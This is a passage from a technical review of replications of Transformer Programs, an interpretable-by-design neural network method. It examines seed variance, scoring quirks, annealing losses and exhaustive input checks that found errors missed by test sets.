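The group added a new task in which the network reads two numbers of one or two digits each, digit by digit, and returns the digits of their sum. In a second version, a letter before each digit marks its place value, so 31+456 becomes b3c1+a4b5c6. They ran the full grid search on both versions and judged the results similar to those of small ordinary transformers trained on a similar amount of data. In networks with more layers and heads, the version without letters did better, even though the letters should help a network line up the digits.

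A possible reason is that the letters were misleading hints whenever the two numbers had different lengths. In the examples that Lee and colleagues used for a later version of the task, the letters restart at the left of each number, so 9+99 becomes a9+a9b9 and the two units digits have different letters. The 2024 code may have done the same.

Lee and colleagues also found that the addition generator they had inherited limited the second number to one digit. The task as described has 110 × 110 = 12,100 possible inputs, counting 01 and 1 as different, as Oosterlaar and colleagues did, but this limit reduces them to 1,100. If the 2024 scores came from that generator, they are for a much smaller task than the report describes.

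### Reading the extracted code

Oosterlaar and colleagues also tried to work out how the trained networks solve their tasks. They went through the 300-line Sort program from the paper and then looked at programs from their own runs, but couldn't follow the overall flow of information well enough to draw firm conclusions. They attributed this partly to their inexperience with RASP, and still considered the method a good first step.

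This is the experience of four students, not a controlled test of readability. Still, it means their replication provides almost no evidence on whether retrained networks use the algorithms described in 2023. Sochirca and colleagues didn't compare programs for the original tasks either.

They did explain one head pattern in a network for a new task, Shift, which moves every letter one place to the left and the first letter to the end. In a one-layer network with 100% accuracy, one head copies the letter from the next position, except at the last position, where it copies from the first. The rule is easy to follow, but by itself it works only for strings that fill all seven positions. Their other new task, run-length encoding, turns "aaabcc" into "a3b1c2". A network of the same size reached 79% accuracy on it, and their description of its heads is too general to reconstruct an algorithm from.

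### The published sizes without a search

Sochirca and colleagues retrained models on the five tasks that use lists of symbols. They took the numbers of layers, heads and MLPs from the published table and kept these fixed when they increased the maximum input length and the vocabulary.

| Maximum length | Vocabulary | Reverse | Histogram | Double histogram | Sort | Most-Freq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
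| 8 | 8 | 99.74% | 99.95% | 64.11% | 99.98% | 82.07% |
| 16 | 8 | 62.84% | 99.92% | 81.74% | 99.12% | 74.75% |
| 16 | 16 | 42.06% | 99.93% | 71.30% | 88.09% | 53.76% |

Friedman and colleagues ran a new grid search for each input size, so their scores on the larger tasks should be somewhat higher. For Reverse they were much higher, at 72.2% and 60.3%. For Sort the gaps were 0.4 and 3.5 points, and for Most-Freq they were within a point. The general decline on larger inputs therefore reproduced well, and for Reverse, the decline seems to have looked smaller in the original results because of the search.

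Next, the group varied the dataset size from 5,000 to 100,000 examples to see whether more data would make up for the decline. Accuracy on Reverse at length 16 with the small vocabulary rose from 41.3% to 78.0%, while Histogram and Most-Freq barely changed. Accuracy on Sort with the largest inputs rose from 82.1% to 88.7% when the dataset doubled to 10,000 examples, then levelled off at around 89%.

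If the group kept the original 250 passes through the data, more data also meant more updates, from about 2,000 on the smallest dataset to about 39,000 on the largest. The temperature then fell proportionally more slowly per update. The gain on Reverse could come from any of these changes.

The runs with 20,000 examples used the same settings as the first experiment, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of the noise. The two scores were 81.74% and 70.97% on Double histogram at length 16, and 42.06% and 47.22% on Reverse with the larger vocabulary. Sochirca and colleagues suspected overfitting when accuracy on that version of Reverse fell from 54.9% to 51.0% between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, but this drop is smaller than the difference between the two Reverse runs with identical settings.

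Their Most-Freq scores make the published figure look unusually low. At the default input size, they report six scores between 79.3% and 82.1%, all above the 75.69% that Friedman and colleagues chose as their best. If these were six independent runs from the same distribution as the original five at that size, the chance that all six would beat all five would be 1 in 462. Some difference in code, data or scoring is therefore more likely than luck, unless the six runs shared a favourable seed. However, a difference that affected all Most-Freq runs should also have raised the scores at length 16, and those hardly differ from the original ones. Lai-Dang and colleagues report 76.44% for the original method, close to the published score, which makes the higher scores harder to explain.

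### Best runs and typical runs

The two groups tested different claims. Oosterlaar and colleagues repeated the selection procedure, which tests whether a search finds a network as good as the published one. Sochirca and colleagues tested the configuration the original search chose. If they trained one network per setting, as seems likely, their scores are closer to what someone would get by training the published configuration once.

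The best of five runs and a single run can give very different results without anyone making a mistake. If only one seed in five succeeds, the best of five will probably succeed and a single run probably won't, so one group could report that the result reproduces and the other that it doesn't. For Reverse, Histogram and Sort, almost every run at the default size succeeds, so the choice of design hardly matters.

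### The gap on Double histogram

On Double histogram, Sochirca and colleagues scored 34 points below the published 98.40%. At the default input size, their five dataset sizes gave consistently low scores of 67.4%, 63.5%, 65.5%, 67.8% and 67.2%. A shortage of data does not explain the gap, because using 20 times as much data made no difference.

Sochirca and colleagues suggested that the original group might have adjusted some hyperparameters without reporting it. The 99.67% in Oosterlaar and colleagues' hidden table counts against this, since that group used the published size and left the other settings unchanged. The unreported difference could instead be in Sochirca and colleagues' own runs. One wrong setting for this task would have lowered all six scores, but nothing in their description points to one. Lai-Dang and colleagues also got a low score with the original method, 66.78%, which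 makes a mistake by a single group less likely. However, the settings they list include weight decay and only 10,000 training examples, so the comparison is imperfect.

Seed selection could explain the gap without any error. Lee and colleagues later found that sequence accuracy on this task ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% across seeds. Let p be the probability that a run at the published size succeeds. If all runs are independent, the chance of six failures for one group and at least one success in five for the other is

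(1 − p)⁶ · ( 1 − (1 − p)⁵ )

This probability peaks at 22%, when p is about 11%, and falls to 1.5% at p = 50%. Luck is therefore a reasonable explanation if few seeds succeed, but a poor one if half do.

The six failures would be less surprising if Sochirca and colleagues used one seed throughout, because the networks would have started from the same weights and might have got stuck in similar ways. The two runs with 20,000 examples scored 64.11% and 65.55%, but small differences in the data or in rounding could cause that gap even with the same seed. Lai-Dang and colleagues' scores for Reverse and Sort match those of Sochirca and colleagues to two decimal places, which might mean that both groups used the same default seed. This is weak evidence, because scores so close to 100% often coincide and the two groups' Most-Freq scores are more than five points apart.

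In *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs*, a Princeton project report, Menon and Beloglazov used one seed for all their networks and scored 99.88% on Double histogram with the original architecture. A single run can evidently succeed, although they had changed the learning rate to 0.02 and the final temperature to 0.1, and either change may have helped. Their score fell to 64.48% at length 16, while Sochirca and colleagues scored higher at length 16 than at length 8. Longer inputs should make the task harder, so Sochirca and colleagues' low scores at length 8 look more like training failures than a limit of the architecture.

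On this evidence, the most likely cause is uneven training across seeds, possibly made worse by a reused seed. Training the published configuration with 20 new seeds would test this directly. Friedman and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes per network, so the test would take at most five hours on one of their GPUs. Even if only 11% of seeds succeed, the test would have a 90% chance of producing at least one success, and the full list of scores would show how typical 64% is.

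## A sweep of 2,160 training runs: seeds, scoring and training schedules (2026)

The student groups of 2024 did not show how often training succeeds, because one reported only its best runs and the other probably trained one network per setting. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues repeated the wider 2024 grid on nine tasks, which were the original seven plus addition with and without hint letters. For each task, they trained all 48 configurations with five seeds each, keeping the original learning rate, training length and temperature schedule. They also published their seed numbers, reported some of the weaker runs and scored whole answers as well as single positions.

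### Whole answers

The table sets their selected run for each task beside the token accuracy that Friedman and colleagues reported in 2023.

| Task | Token accuracy, 2023 | Token accuracy, 2026 | Sequence accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Dyck-1 | 99.30% | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Dyck-2 | 99.09% | 99.35% | 95.75% |
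| Double histogram | 98.40% | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Most-Freq | 75.69% | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition with hints | – | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Addition | – | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The 2023 token accuracies are reproducible as best-of-sweep results. The best 2026 score is equal or higher on all seven tasks, as expected when comparing the best of 240 runs with the best of 40. The 2024 sweep by Oosterlaar and colleagues also had 240 runs per task, and none of the 2026 scores is higher than theirs. These two sweeps differ by more than one percentage point only on double histogram (99.99% in 2024 and 98.41% in 2026).

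Scoring whole answers affects accuracy much more on some tasks than on others, because errors cluster differently. Every bracket string has 15 scored positions, so the two Dyck-1 scores imply an average of 1.2 wrong labels per failed string. On Double histogram, a failed input is wrong at around half of its positions or more, probably because symbols that occur equally often share an answer. Its token and sequence accuracy are therefore within a point of each other. On Most-Freq, which Lee and colleagues call frequency ranking, five rankings in six contain an error.

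They selected the Most-Freq network by token accuracy. Another run got more rankings entirely right (19.1%), so the choice of score also affects which network a paper presents as its best.

### Filler in the token scores

Token accuracy on addition and Most-Freq includes positions that hold no part of the answer. The network outputs one symbol per input position, and the answer is usually shorter than the input, so the data generator fills the remaining positions with a marker. The inherited scoring code ignores ordinary padding but counts these markers.

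For 12 + 34, the input has six positions, including a start marker and the plus sign. The code scores five outputs (4, 6 and three fillers), so a network that gets both digits wrong can have a token accuracy of 60%. With hint letters, the code scores nine outputs (a, 4, b, 6 and five fillers), and a network can reach 78% with no correct digits. The format therefore explains part of the higher token accuracy for addition with hints. Sequence accuracy, which gives no credit for filler alone, is also higher with hints, at 39.66% compared with 2.73%.

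### The spread over seeds

Sequence accuracy across seeds ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% on Double histogram, from 24.0% to 39.7% on addition with hints, and from 6.7% to 19.1% on Most-Freq. On plain addition, three of the five seeds scored zero, so the selected network's 2.73% is better than a typical run.

The Double histogram range helps explain why the 2024 reruns disagreed so much. A network with 32% sequence accuracy makes at least one error on 68% of inputs. Since inputs have at most seven symbols, its token accuracy can't be above about 90% and may be far lower. The 64.11% that Sochirca and colleagues got is unsurprising for a single run if results vary this much between seeds. The published 98.40% fairly reports what a search can find, but it doesn't reliably predict the result of one training run.

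For Most-Freq, the published best score is lower than that of a typical run. In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues trained five seeds with four layers, 16 heads and two MLPs per layer. Token accuracy ranged from 80.90% to 82.40%, above the 75.69% from 2023. Their network was larger than the published one, but the 2024 rerun at the published size also scored around 80%. Networks with such similar token accuracy may still differ in quality, since the share of complete rankings varied almost threefold across the baseline seeds.

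High accuracy on Sort seems typical. Five networks trained with different seeds each got at most 20 of the 19,530 possible lists wrong. Lee and colleagues don't give a spread for Reverse, so the evidence that most of its runs succeed still comes mainly from the 2024 rerun.

### Two faults in the addition data

Lee and colleagues corrected two faults in the addition generator. It had limited the second number to one digit, which made the arithmetic easier because the tens digit of the first number could change only through a carry. It had also stored a sum such as 24 as one token, so the network had to choose among 109 possible sums (0 to 108) at one position, which is probably harder for a linear classifier than choosing each digit separately. Splitting the sums into digits also changes the number of scored answer positions. If Oosterlaar and colleagues used the uncorrected generator, there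 is no simple way to adjust their addition scores for comparison with the 2026 ones.

The faults might also explain why the two sweeps gave different results for hint letters. In 2024, larger networks did better without them, while in 2026 the selected network with letters did much better. The letters line up the wrong digits when the two numbers have different lengths. With a one-digit second number, this happens in 1,000 of the 1,100 possible inputs (91%). After the correction, it happens in 2,000 of 12,100 (17%). If the 2024 code placed the letters the same way, they were misleading in most of its examples. Training with and without letters on both versions of the data would test this explanation.

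### Accuracy lost during annealing

A soft network can carry information that a hard one cannot. Suppose an attention head puts 60% of its weight on a position holding a 3 and 40% on a position holding a 7. The head outputs a vector with 0.6 in the slot for 3 and 0.4 in the slot for 7, and a later MLP can read both digits from it. In the hard network, the head copies only the 3. If the rest of the network also relied on the 7, its answer may be wrong.

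Lee and colleagues measured this loss in an addition network outside the baseline grid. It had four layers with 24 heads and 8 MLPs each, and they trained it on a different mix of examples. After 71 of 500 passes through the data, the soft model had a sequence accuracy of 90.50%. The Python program extracted from the same weights got 14.16% of answers right. The scoring can't explain the gap, because the program had to get only the digits right, while the soft model also had to get the filler right.

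Under the default schedule, the temperature after 71 of 500 passes would still be about 1.3. At that temperature, two options whose scores differ by 1 split the weight 68% to 32%, ignoring the noise. Many choices probably still had their weight spread over several options, so the extraction discarded much of what the network was using.

Lowering the temperature further brings the soft and hard models closer together, but the network can lose accuracy as this happens. The same run ended at 56.12%, 34 points below its soft peak, most likely because the network had come to depend on mixtures and only partly adapted as they disappeared.

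A high soft peak did not reliably predict a good final network either. The seed with the best final score among these runs, 69.60%, did not have the highest peak. A network of the same size trained for only 150 passes reached 76.30%, so these runs provide no evidence that slower annealing helps.

The results for Double histogram suggest that annealing can also cause the large differences between seeds. Lee and colleagues trained five networks for 300 passes on a larger dataset with a different mix of examples. All five soft models peaked above 99.89% sequence accuracy, but four lost accuracy during annealing, and the final programs scored 32.0%, 92.1%, 77.3%, 96.9% and 100%. The baseline seeds had a similar spread, so the cause may well be the same, but the paper does not give their soft scores.

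Readers therefore need to know whether a score comes from a hard or a soft model. Lee and colleagues normally evaluate the final hard model, but their improved Most-Freq result, a sequence accuracy of 57.60%, comes from a soft model. Comparing it with the hard baseline's 16.45% could overstate the improvement.

### Deeper networks, more data and other schedules

Lee and colleagues also tried larger networks and several changes to training. Their hand-written programs for the bracket tasks use six layers, two more than the maximum in the grid, so the researchers trained six-layer networks with five seeds per task. On Dyck-1, sequence accuracies ranged from 90.15% to 97.55%, below the grid's best of 98.60%. On Dyck-2, they ranged from 81.90% to 96.50%, with the highest slightly above the grid's best of 95.75%.

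This is weak evidence against deeper networks, because it compares the best of five runs with the best of 240. One of the five Dyck-2 networks scored higher than every run in the grid, though only by the equivalent of 15 strings in a test set of 2,000. A fairer test would compare the six-layer seeds with five seeds of a single four-layer configuration. The experiment does show that six layers are not enough to make training reliable, since the five seeds averaged 95.2% on Dyck-1 and 88.2% on Dyck-2.

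They tried three other changes on Most-Freq, using the network with four layers, 16 heads and two MLPs per layer. The table gives token accuracy over the same five seeds.

| Training | Lowest seed | Highest seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, 20,000 examples requested | 80.90% | 82.40% | 81.78% |
| Unmodified, 50,000 examples requested | 68.01% | 70.11% | 69.16% |
| Adaptive Transformer Programs, reimplemented | 60.13% | 68.91% | 64.98% |
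| Cyclic temperature | 47.63% | 59.33% | 55.38% |

The drop with more data is surprising. The worst network trained on less data beat the best one trained on more, so unlucky seeds don't explain it. At a fixed number of passes, the larger dataset means about 2.5 times as many updates, and the temperature falls more slowly per update. But Sochirca and colleagues saw no such drop with up to 100,000 examples. Their network was smaller, with three layers and eight heads. Nothing in either study explains the difference, so for now the harm from extra data is best treated as specific to one set-up.

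The cyclic schedule lowered the temperature in three cycles, starting each time from 2 instead of 3. Accuracy fell by 26 points, even though raising the temperature again might let a network escape from poor early choices. The comparison did not control for changes in the data, so the cycles may not have caused the whole drop.

Two changes to the addition runs had much smaller effects. Position coupling, which gives digits of the same place value the same position number, changed mean token accuracy from 91.61% to 90.87%. A recipe with entropy regularisation, which usually discourages spreading weight evenly across options, raised the mean to 93.03%, but it also used more data and twice as many passes. It helped the two weakest seeds and hurt the strongest, a pattern that chance alone often produces when researchers rerun the best and worst of five seeds.

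### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang and colleagues had presented Adaptive Transformer Programs at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, as a way to improve both training and accuracy. One of their three changes concerns the soft choices. Sparsemax converts scores into weights, as softmax does, but it can give an option exactly zero weight. For scores of 2 and 1 at a temperature of 1, softmax gives 73% and 27%, while sparsemax gives 100% and 0%. The new method blends the two:

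y = (1 − α) · y_soft + α · y_sparse, with α = (τ₁ − τ)/(τ₁ − τ₂)

As the temperature τ falls from τ₁ to τ₂, α rises from 0 to 1, so the network moves from softmax to sparsemax.

The second change, uncertainty-aware attention, lets a head combine its usual rule for matching values with a graded score for each position. A small network sets how much each contributes, based on how uncertain the usual rule is. The third change adds position information to the numbers that numerical heads sum, which could help with Most-Freq, where breaking ties depends on which symbol came first.

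Lai-Dang and colleagues report 91.81% on Double histogram, up from 66.78% with the original method, and 80.80% on Most-Freq, up from 76.44%. Scores on the other tasks changed by less than half a point. Other groups have scored higher with the original method on both tasks. It has reached more than 98% on Double histogram in several searches, and on Most-Freq, all five unmodified networks that Lee and colleagues trained on the smaller dataset beat 80.80%. These comparisons mix different datasets and network sizes, but they suggest that the baseline was weak. Lai-Dang and colleagues describe a grid search for the new method and for standard transformers, but don't mention one for the original Transformer Programs.

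Results on longer inputs were mixed. On Reverse at length 16 with the small vocabulary, the new method reached 83.11%, compared with the 72.2% that Friedman and colleagues reported. On Sort with length and vocabulary size both at 16, it reached 87.6%, below the original 91.6%.

Lai-Dang and colleagues also trained Most-Freq networks with every combination of the three changes. Averaged over the settings of the other two changes, uncertainty-aware attention added 3.4 points, and it helped in all four comparisons. Position information added 1.3 points on average, and the smooth transition made almost no difference. The paper gives one score per combination and no spread over seeds, so the smaller effects could be noise.

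Lee and colleagues got a mean accuracy of 64.98% when they implemented the three changes themselves, against 81.78% without them. Differences between random seeds can't explain a gap this large, but the gap is weak evidence against the original method. If the changes had no effect, accuracy should have stayed near 81.78%, and even the worst combination in the original experiments scored 73.61%. The reimplementation may therefore differ from the original in some important detail.

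Such a difference could easily have arisen, because the paper doesn't give the transition temperatures τ₁ and τ₂ or link to any code. Its appendix also sets α to 1 above τ₁ and to 0 below τ₂, the reverse of what the formula implies. Someone who followed the appendix literally would train with sparsemax at high temperatures, when the network is supposed to be exploring.

The reimplementation also used a larger network, with four layers and 16 heads, whereas Lai-Dang and colleagues searched networks with two or three layers and four or eight heads. It was run only on Most-Freq, so the larger gain reported on Double histogram remains untested. The claim that the new programs are shorter (894 lines instead of 1,334 on Most-Freq) is also untested. The original paper doesn't state whether its accuracies are for soft networks or extracted programs, which differed by 76 points in the addition example.

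A run at the original size and settings would be a better starting point. If it failed to reach about 80%, the replicators would know that the problem was in their code or the published description before they tried a larger network. Without that run, the result mainly shows that the method is hard to reproduce from the paper alone.

### What the architecture can express

A low score can mean that no good solution exists within the architecture, or that training failed to find one. To tell these apart, Lee and colleagues wrote programs by hand for seven of the nine tasks. A correct hand-written program proves that the operations can solve the task up to a given input size, but it doesn't rule out a smaller solution.

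The two-layer solution described earlier is enough for Reverse, but the selected network had four layers with 16 heads and still made mistakes. The hand-written program for Sort uses three layers, which is more than the task needs, because the counting method described earlier uses only one and a one-layer network had already reached 100% in 2024.

The addition program works out what each column does to a carry. A column that sums to 10 or more produces a carry, one that sums to 8 or less stops any incoming carry, and one that sums to 9 passes it on. In 47 + 58, the units sum to 15 and produce a carry. The tens sum to 9, so they pass it on, and the answer is 105. Passing carries along takes one layer per digit, and the whole program needs n + 2 layers for n-digit numbers.

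For two-digit numbers that makes four layers, which is within the grid. The comparison isn't exact, because the program pads its numbers to a fixed width and the learned task has no such padding. But such networks can certainly learn to do better than the baseline's 2.73%. A different mix of training examples, more data and larger variables together raised sequence accuracy to 58.48% with the same numbers of layers, heads and MLPs.

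Dyck-1 can be solved with fewer layers than the six in the bracket programs. Two numerical heads count the opening and closing brackets so far, and an MLP records whether the difference is positive, zero or negative. A head in the next layer checks whether the difference was negative at any earlier position. For the string "())(", the differences are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The counts are equal at the last position, but the earlier −1 shows that the string is already invalid. This solution takes two layers, or three if the heads can't include the current bracket in their counts, so the remaining Dyck-1 errors are more likely to come from training than from a lack of depth in the grid.

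It is harder to tell whether the low Most-Freq scores are a failure of training. The hand-written program has only two layers, but it relies on a lookup table that takes the count and first position of every symbol. The table grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V the number of symbols, so with N = 8 and V = 6 it has on the order of 262,000 entries. In the trained networks, each MLP reads only two variables, and a table for two categorical variables with eight values each has 64 entries. The hand-written program therefore shows that a Transformer Program with much larger MLPs could rank symbols correctly, but not that any network in the grid could. To show that training failed, someone would have to build a solution from two-input MLPs within four layers.

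## Checking every input: errors that test accuracy missed (2026)

Most scores for Transformer Programs come from test sets of about 2,000 inputs, which can miss rare errors. Lee and colleagues tested several of their networks on every possible short input and found wrong answers in programs that had scored 100% on their test sets.

### Two ways to search for errors

Their first method uses Z3, a solver that takes a list of logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. An open-source tool rebuilds the hard model from its weights and translates its heads, MLPs and classifier into conditions for Z3. The final condition is that the network's answer is wrong. For Histogram inputs of seven symbols, Z3 therefore looks for

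x₁, …, x₇ ∈ {0, …, 5} such that, for some i, outputᵢ ≠ the number of j with xⱼ = xᵢ

When Z3 finds such an input, the researchers run the extracted Python program on it and accept the error only if Python also gives a wrong answer. Otherwise they exclude that input and search again, up to twenty times. They treat a search that reaches this limit or runs out of time as inconclusive.

Running the input in Python catches false alarms, but not errors that Z3 misses. If the translation contains a mistake, Z3 may prove that no input satisfies the conditions even though the real program gets some input wrong. The definition of a wrong answer can also be too narrow. The inherited definition for Most-Freq checks that the program lists every symbol once, in order of frequency, but not that it follows the rule for ties, so a program that got every tie wrong would pass.

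The second method is to run the program on every legal input and compare its answers with the correct ones. This needs no translation, but the number of runs grows quickly with input length.

Z3 was slow even on short inputs. For a Double histogram program with four layers, it took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to rule out errors at total length seven, a start marker plus six symbols. That is about an eighth of a second for each of the 6⁶ = 46,656 possible inputs. At total length eight, Z3 did not finish within eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors.

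In principle, a solver can rule out many inputs at once, which would help most when there are too many to run. With this translation, Z3 became too slow while there were still few enough inputs to run them all. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) developed other techniques for automatically checking programs in C-RASP, a related language.

Even the complete check of the Double histogram program covered only inputs of up to seven symbols, although the network had trained on inputs of up to eight. With six possible symbols, the unchecked eight-symbol inputs make up five-sixths of the training range.

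Lee and colleagues selected networks for the nine tasks, including some they had retrained. Only the networks for Histogram, Sort and Double histogram had no known errors in the range checked. One Dyck-2 program correctly classified a string as broken, then at the next bracket wrongly classified it as still able to become balanced.

### The Histogram program that could not answer seven

The clearest hidden error was in a four-layer Histogram program with a perfect test score. When the input is seven copies of 4, the correct answer is 7 at every position, but the program returns 6.

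The extracted code shows that one head correctly counts seven 4s, but the classifier can only choose from the labels 1 to 6. Those labels come from the training data, where no example had 7 as an answer. The program therefore could not have answered 7, whatever weights it had learned.

Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs consist of one symbol repeated seven times. A training set of 16,000 different inputs drawn uniformly at random has about a 75% chance of containing none of these six. Most replications with new data would therefore have the same gap, and similar test scores would not reveal it.

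Lee and colleagues then ran a second network, with the same configuration but a different seed, on every possible input. It got 42 wrong: the six inputs with seven equal symbols, and 36 of the 216 inputs in which some symbol occurs exactly six times. The label 6 was available, so a missing label can't explain those 36 errors.

A given symbol, such as 2, appears exactly six times in each of 36 possible inputs. One is the list of six 2s, and the other 35 are lists of six 2s and one other symbol, which can be any of five symbols in any of seven places. This matches the number of failures, so perhaps the network had trouble with only one of its six symbols, but the paper doesn't list the failing inputs.

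A test set could easily miss all 42 errors. If it contains 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the domain, the probability of this is

(1 − 42/335,922)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.25) ≈ 78%

A test would need about 24,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A perfect score on 2,000 inputs is compatible, at the 95% level, with an error rate of up to 0.15%, or about 500 errors in this domain. The errors are even easier to miss if the data generator chooses a length first and then the symbols, because they occur only in inputs of six or seven symbols, and such a generator produces fewer of those.

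### A correct count and a wrong ranking

Errors are easy to find in Most-Freq programs, which make far more of them, but harder to explain. For the list 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the correct ranking is 4 3 1, but the best baseline program returns 4 4 1. A second program, which Lee and colleagues trained on different data, returns 4 1 1.

In each program, they took the count from one head and separated its effect on the second position, where the correct answer is 3, from everything else that adds to the scores.

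| | Baseline: answer 3 | Baseline: answer 4 | Second program: answer 3 | Second program: answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| Effect of the count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In the baseline program, the head correctly counts four 4s in the list and passes that count to the first two output positions. The classifier multiplies the count by a weight of about −2.15 for answer 3 and −0.36 for answer 4, which favours 4 by 7.1 points. The remaining terms together favour 3 by only 0.1.

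Favouring 4 is correct at the first position. However, the classifier uses the same weights at every position, and the head gives both positions the same count, so 4 gets the same advantage at the second position. A high count of 4s should make 4 less likely there, because 4 already belongs in the first position. Other parts of the program would have to cancel the advantage, but they don't do so for this list.

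In the second program, the head with the same name instead counts the 3s in the list, but only at positions where the input is a 3. The second position holds a 3, so it receives the correct count of two, which puts 1 ahead of 3 in the program's scores. Answer 4 scored only 0.005 points below 1, so a tiny change in the weights would have brought back the baseline's mistake.

The trace identifies a term that contributes to the program's wrong answer, but it leaves most of the computation unexplained. The baseline program has 2,145 lines of code and 96 heads and MLPs, and the table groups nearly all of them under "everything else". The trace also doesn't show why 3 and 4 are almost tied in that row.

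The count may also feed into later heads and MLPs, so subtracting its direct effect is not the same as removing the head. Even the result of subtracting only the direct effect is uncertain, because the paper doesn't give the size of that effect for the other possible answers, and one of them might have beaten 3. We can't tell from a single list how many of the program's other wrong rankings have the same cause. Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full ranking algorithm of either program.

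### Retraining on the missing cases

To fix the Histogram errors, the researchers included more inputs with large counts in the training data. They aimed to make 45% of the examples high-count lists. In 60% of these lists, all the symbols were equal, and in the others one symbol filled at least half the positions. The researchers then retrained the whole network with five seeds, and all five networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

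This is the best supported of the 2026 accuracy results because it covers every input and every seed. However, five successes out of five are compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate as low as 55%.

One of the retrained programs uses a less obvious mechanism for a simple task. It can tell six copies of a number from seven by using the square of the count. Given seven copies of 4, it counts seven at each position, then adds up those seven counts to get 49. The count favours the answer 6 over 7 by 15.8 points, the sum favours 7 by 89.8, and everything else favours 6 by 60.6, so 7 wins by 13.4. With six copies, the count would be 6 and the sum 36, and 6 would win by 8.2 if everything else stayed the same.

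The same approach did not work reliably for Sort. A baseline program with a perfect test score returned 1 3 3 3 3 3 for a list of six 3s. Lee and colleagues tried six training mixtures with five seeds each and tested every network on all 19,530 legal lists.

| Training data for Sort | Wrong lists for each seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 15% high-count lists | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
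| 30% high-count lists | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| 45% high-count lists | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| 30% lists resembling the remaining errors | 13, 15, 51, 22, 67 | 33.6 |
| Ordinary lists without repeats, plus 30% difficult lists | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
| Ordinary lists without repeats, plus 50% difficult lists | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

With 45% high-count lists in the training data, the model learned to sort the five lists of six equal symbols on every seed, but total errors rose. Based on their analysis, the researchers suggested that repeated difficult lists had displaced other lists from the training data. Displacement may be part of the reason, but if it were the only cause, errors would increase with the share of high-count lists, and they rose less at 45% than at 15% or 30%.

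The last two mixtures kept a base of ordinary lists without repeats. With 30% difficult lists, one network sorted every list correctly, the only one in about 30 exploratory runs to do so. The median fell from nine errors to two, so the typical seed may have improved too, but another seed made 68 errors. With 50%, the seed that had made no errors at 30% made 14. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish a reliable repair.

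These differences would be hard to see in ordinary test scores. A network that sorts nine lists incorrectly would have about a 38% chance of a perfect score on 2,000 different lists drawn at random. Even the worst network in the table sorts 97% of all lists correctly.

### When the test changes too

The comparisons before and after retraining are fair for Histogram and Sort because the researchers checked every network on the same complete set of inputs. For other tasks, they changed the test data along with the training data.

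The improved Most-Freq score of 57.60% comes from a soft model and was also measured on a different test distribution. The new data excluded lists of one or two symbols, and the target was for 40% of lists to have at least three symbols tied for most frequent. About 12% of all possible lists of three to seven symbols have such a tie. It's unclear whether this made the test harder. Ties can be difficult, but if every symbol occurs just once, the correct ranking is the same as the input.

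A larger problem with the improved addition score of 58.48% is that the generator allowed repeats and did not keep the training and test sums apart. Lee and colleagues requested 50,000 examples, and a quarter of them add two one-digit numbers, although only 100 such sums exist.

Without leading zeros, there are only 10,000 possible addition problems using one- or two-digit numbers. If four-fifths of the 50,000 examples went into training and the test used the same mix, about 96% of the test problems would also have appeared in training. The 58.48% accuracy would then mostly measure how well the network learned its training examples. The final addition network, with 76.30% accuracy, still drops a carry in 19 + 22 and answers 31.

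### How much of the domain training covers

Most of the original tasks have few enough possible inputs that a training set can cover a noticeable share of them. This table assumes 16,000 different training inputs, as Friedman and colleagues describe.

| Task | Possible inputs | Share in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, Reverse | 19,530 | 82% |
| Dyck-1 | 32,768 | 49% |
| Histogram, Double histogram, Most-Freq | 335,922 | 5% |
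| Dyck-2 | about 1.07 billion | 0.0015% |

The 2023 paper describes drawing strings until 20,000 of them are different. This would never finish for Sort and Reverse, which have fewer than 20,000 possible inputs, so the released code evidently works differently. Sochirca and colleagues built on that code and completed Reverse runs with 50,000 and 100,000 requested examples at the original input size. Unless they changed how it draws examples, the code must either keep repeats or accept fewer examples than requested. The data split also seems to differ slightly from the published one. Lee and colleagues requested 20,000 Most-Freq examples and got 16,200 for training, which is what remains after setting aside a tenth of the data and then a tenth of the rest.

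Oosterlaar and colleagues explain that the code generates one dataset and then splits it, so it matters whether the code removes repeated lists before the split. If it does, training covers at most about four-fifths of the possible Sort lists, and no test list appears in training. If it doesn't, the same list can end up in both sets.

The overlap could be large. Suppose the generator picks each length from one to six equally often and 16,000 of the examples go into training. The training set would then contain only about a quarter of the 19,530 possible lists but about 79% of the test lists, because short lists repeat often. If all lists were equally likely, both shares would be about 56%. In either case, most of the held-out score would come from lists that were also in the training set.

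Checking every list removes much of this uncertainty. Even if training had covered four-fifths of the domain and all 20 errors of the worst unmodified Sort network were among the remaining lists, that network would have sorted more than 99% of the unseen lists correctly. The unmodified networks therefore did more than memorise individual lists.

Reverse has the same set of possible inputs, and its best baseline network returned 3 3 3 for the list 3 1 3. There are only 125 lists of three symbols, so the training data probably included this one. If so, the network got a training example wrong rather than failing to generalise.

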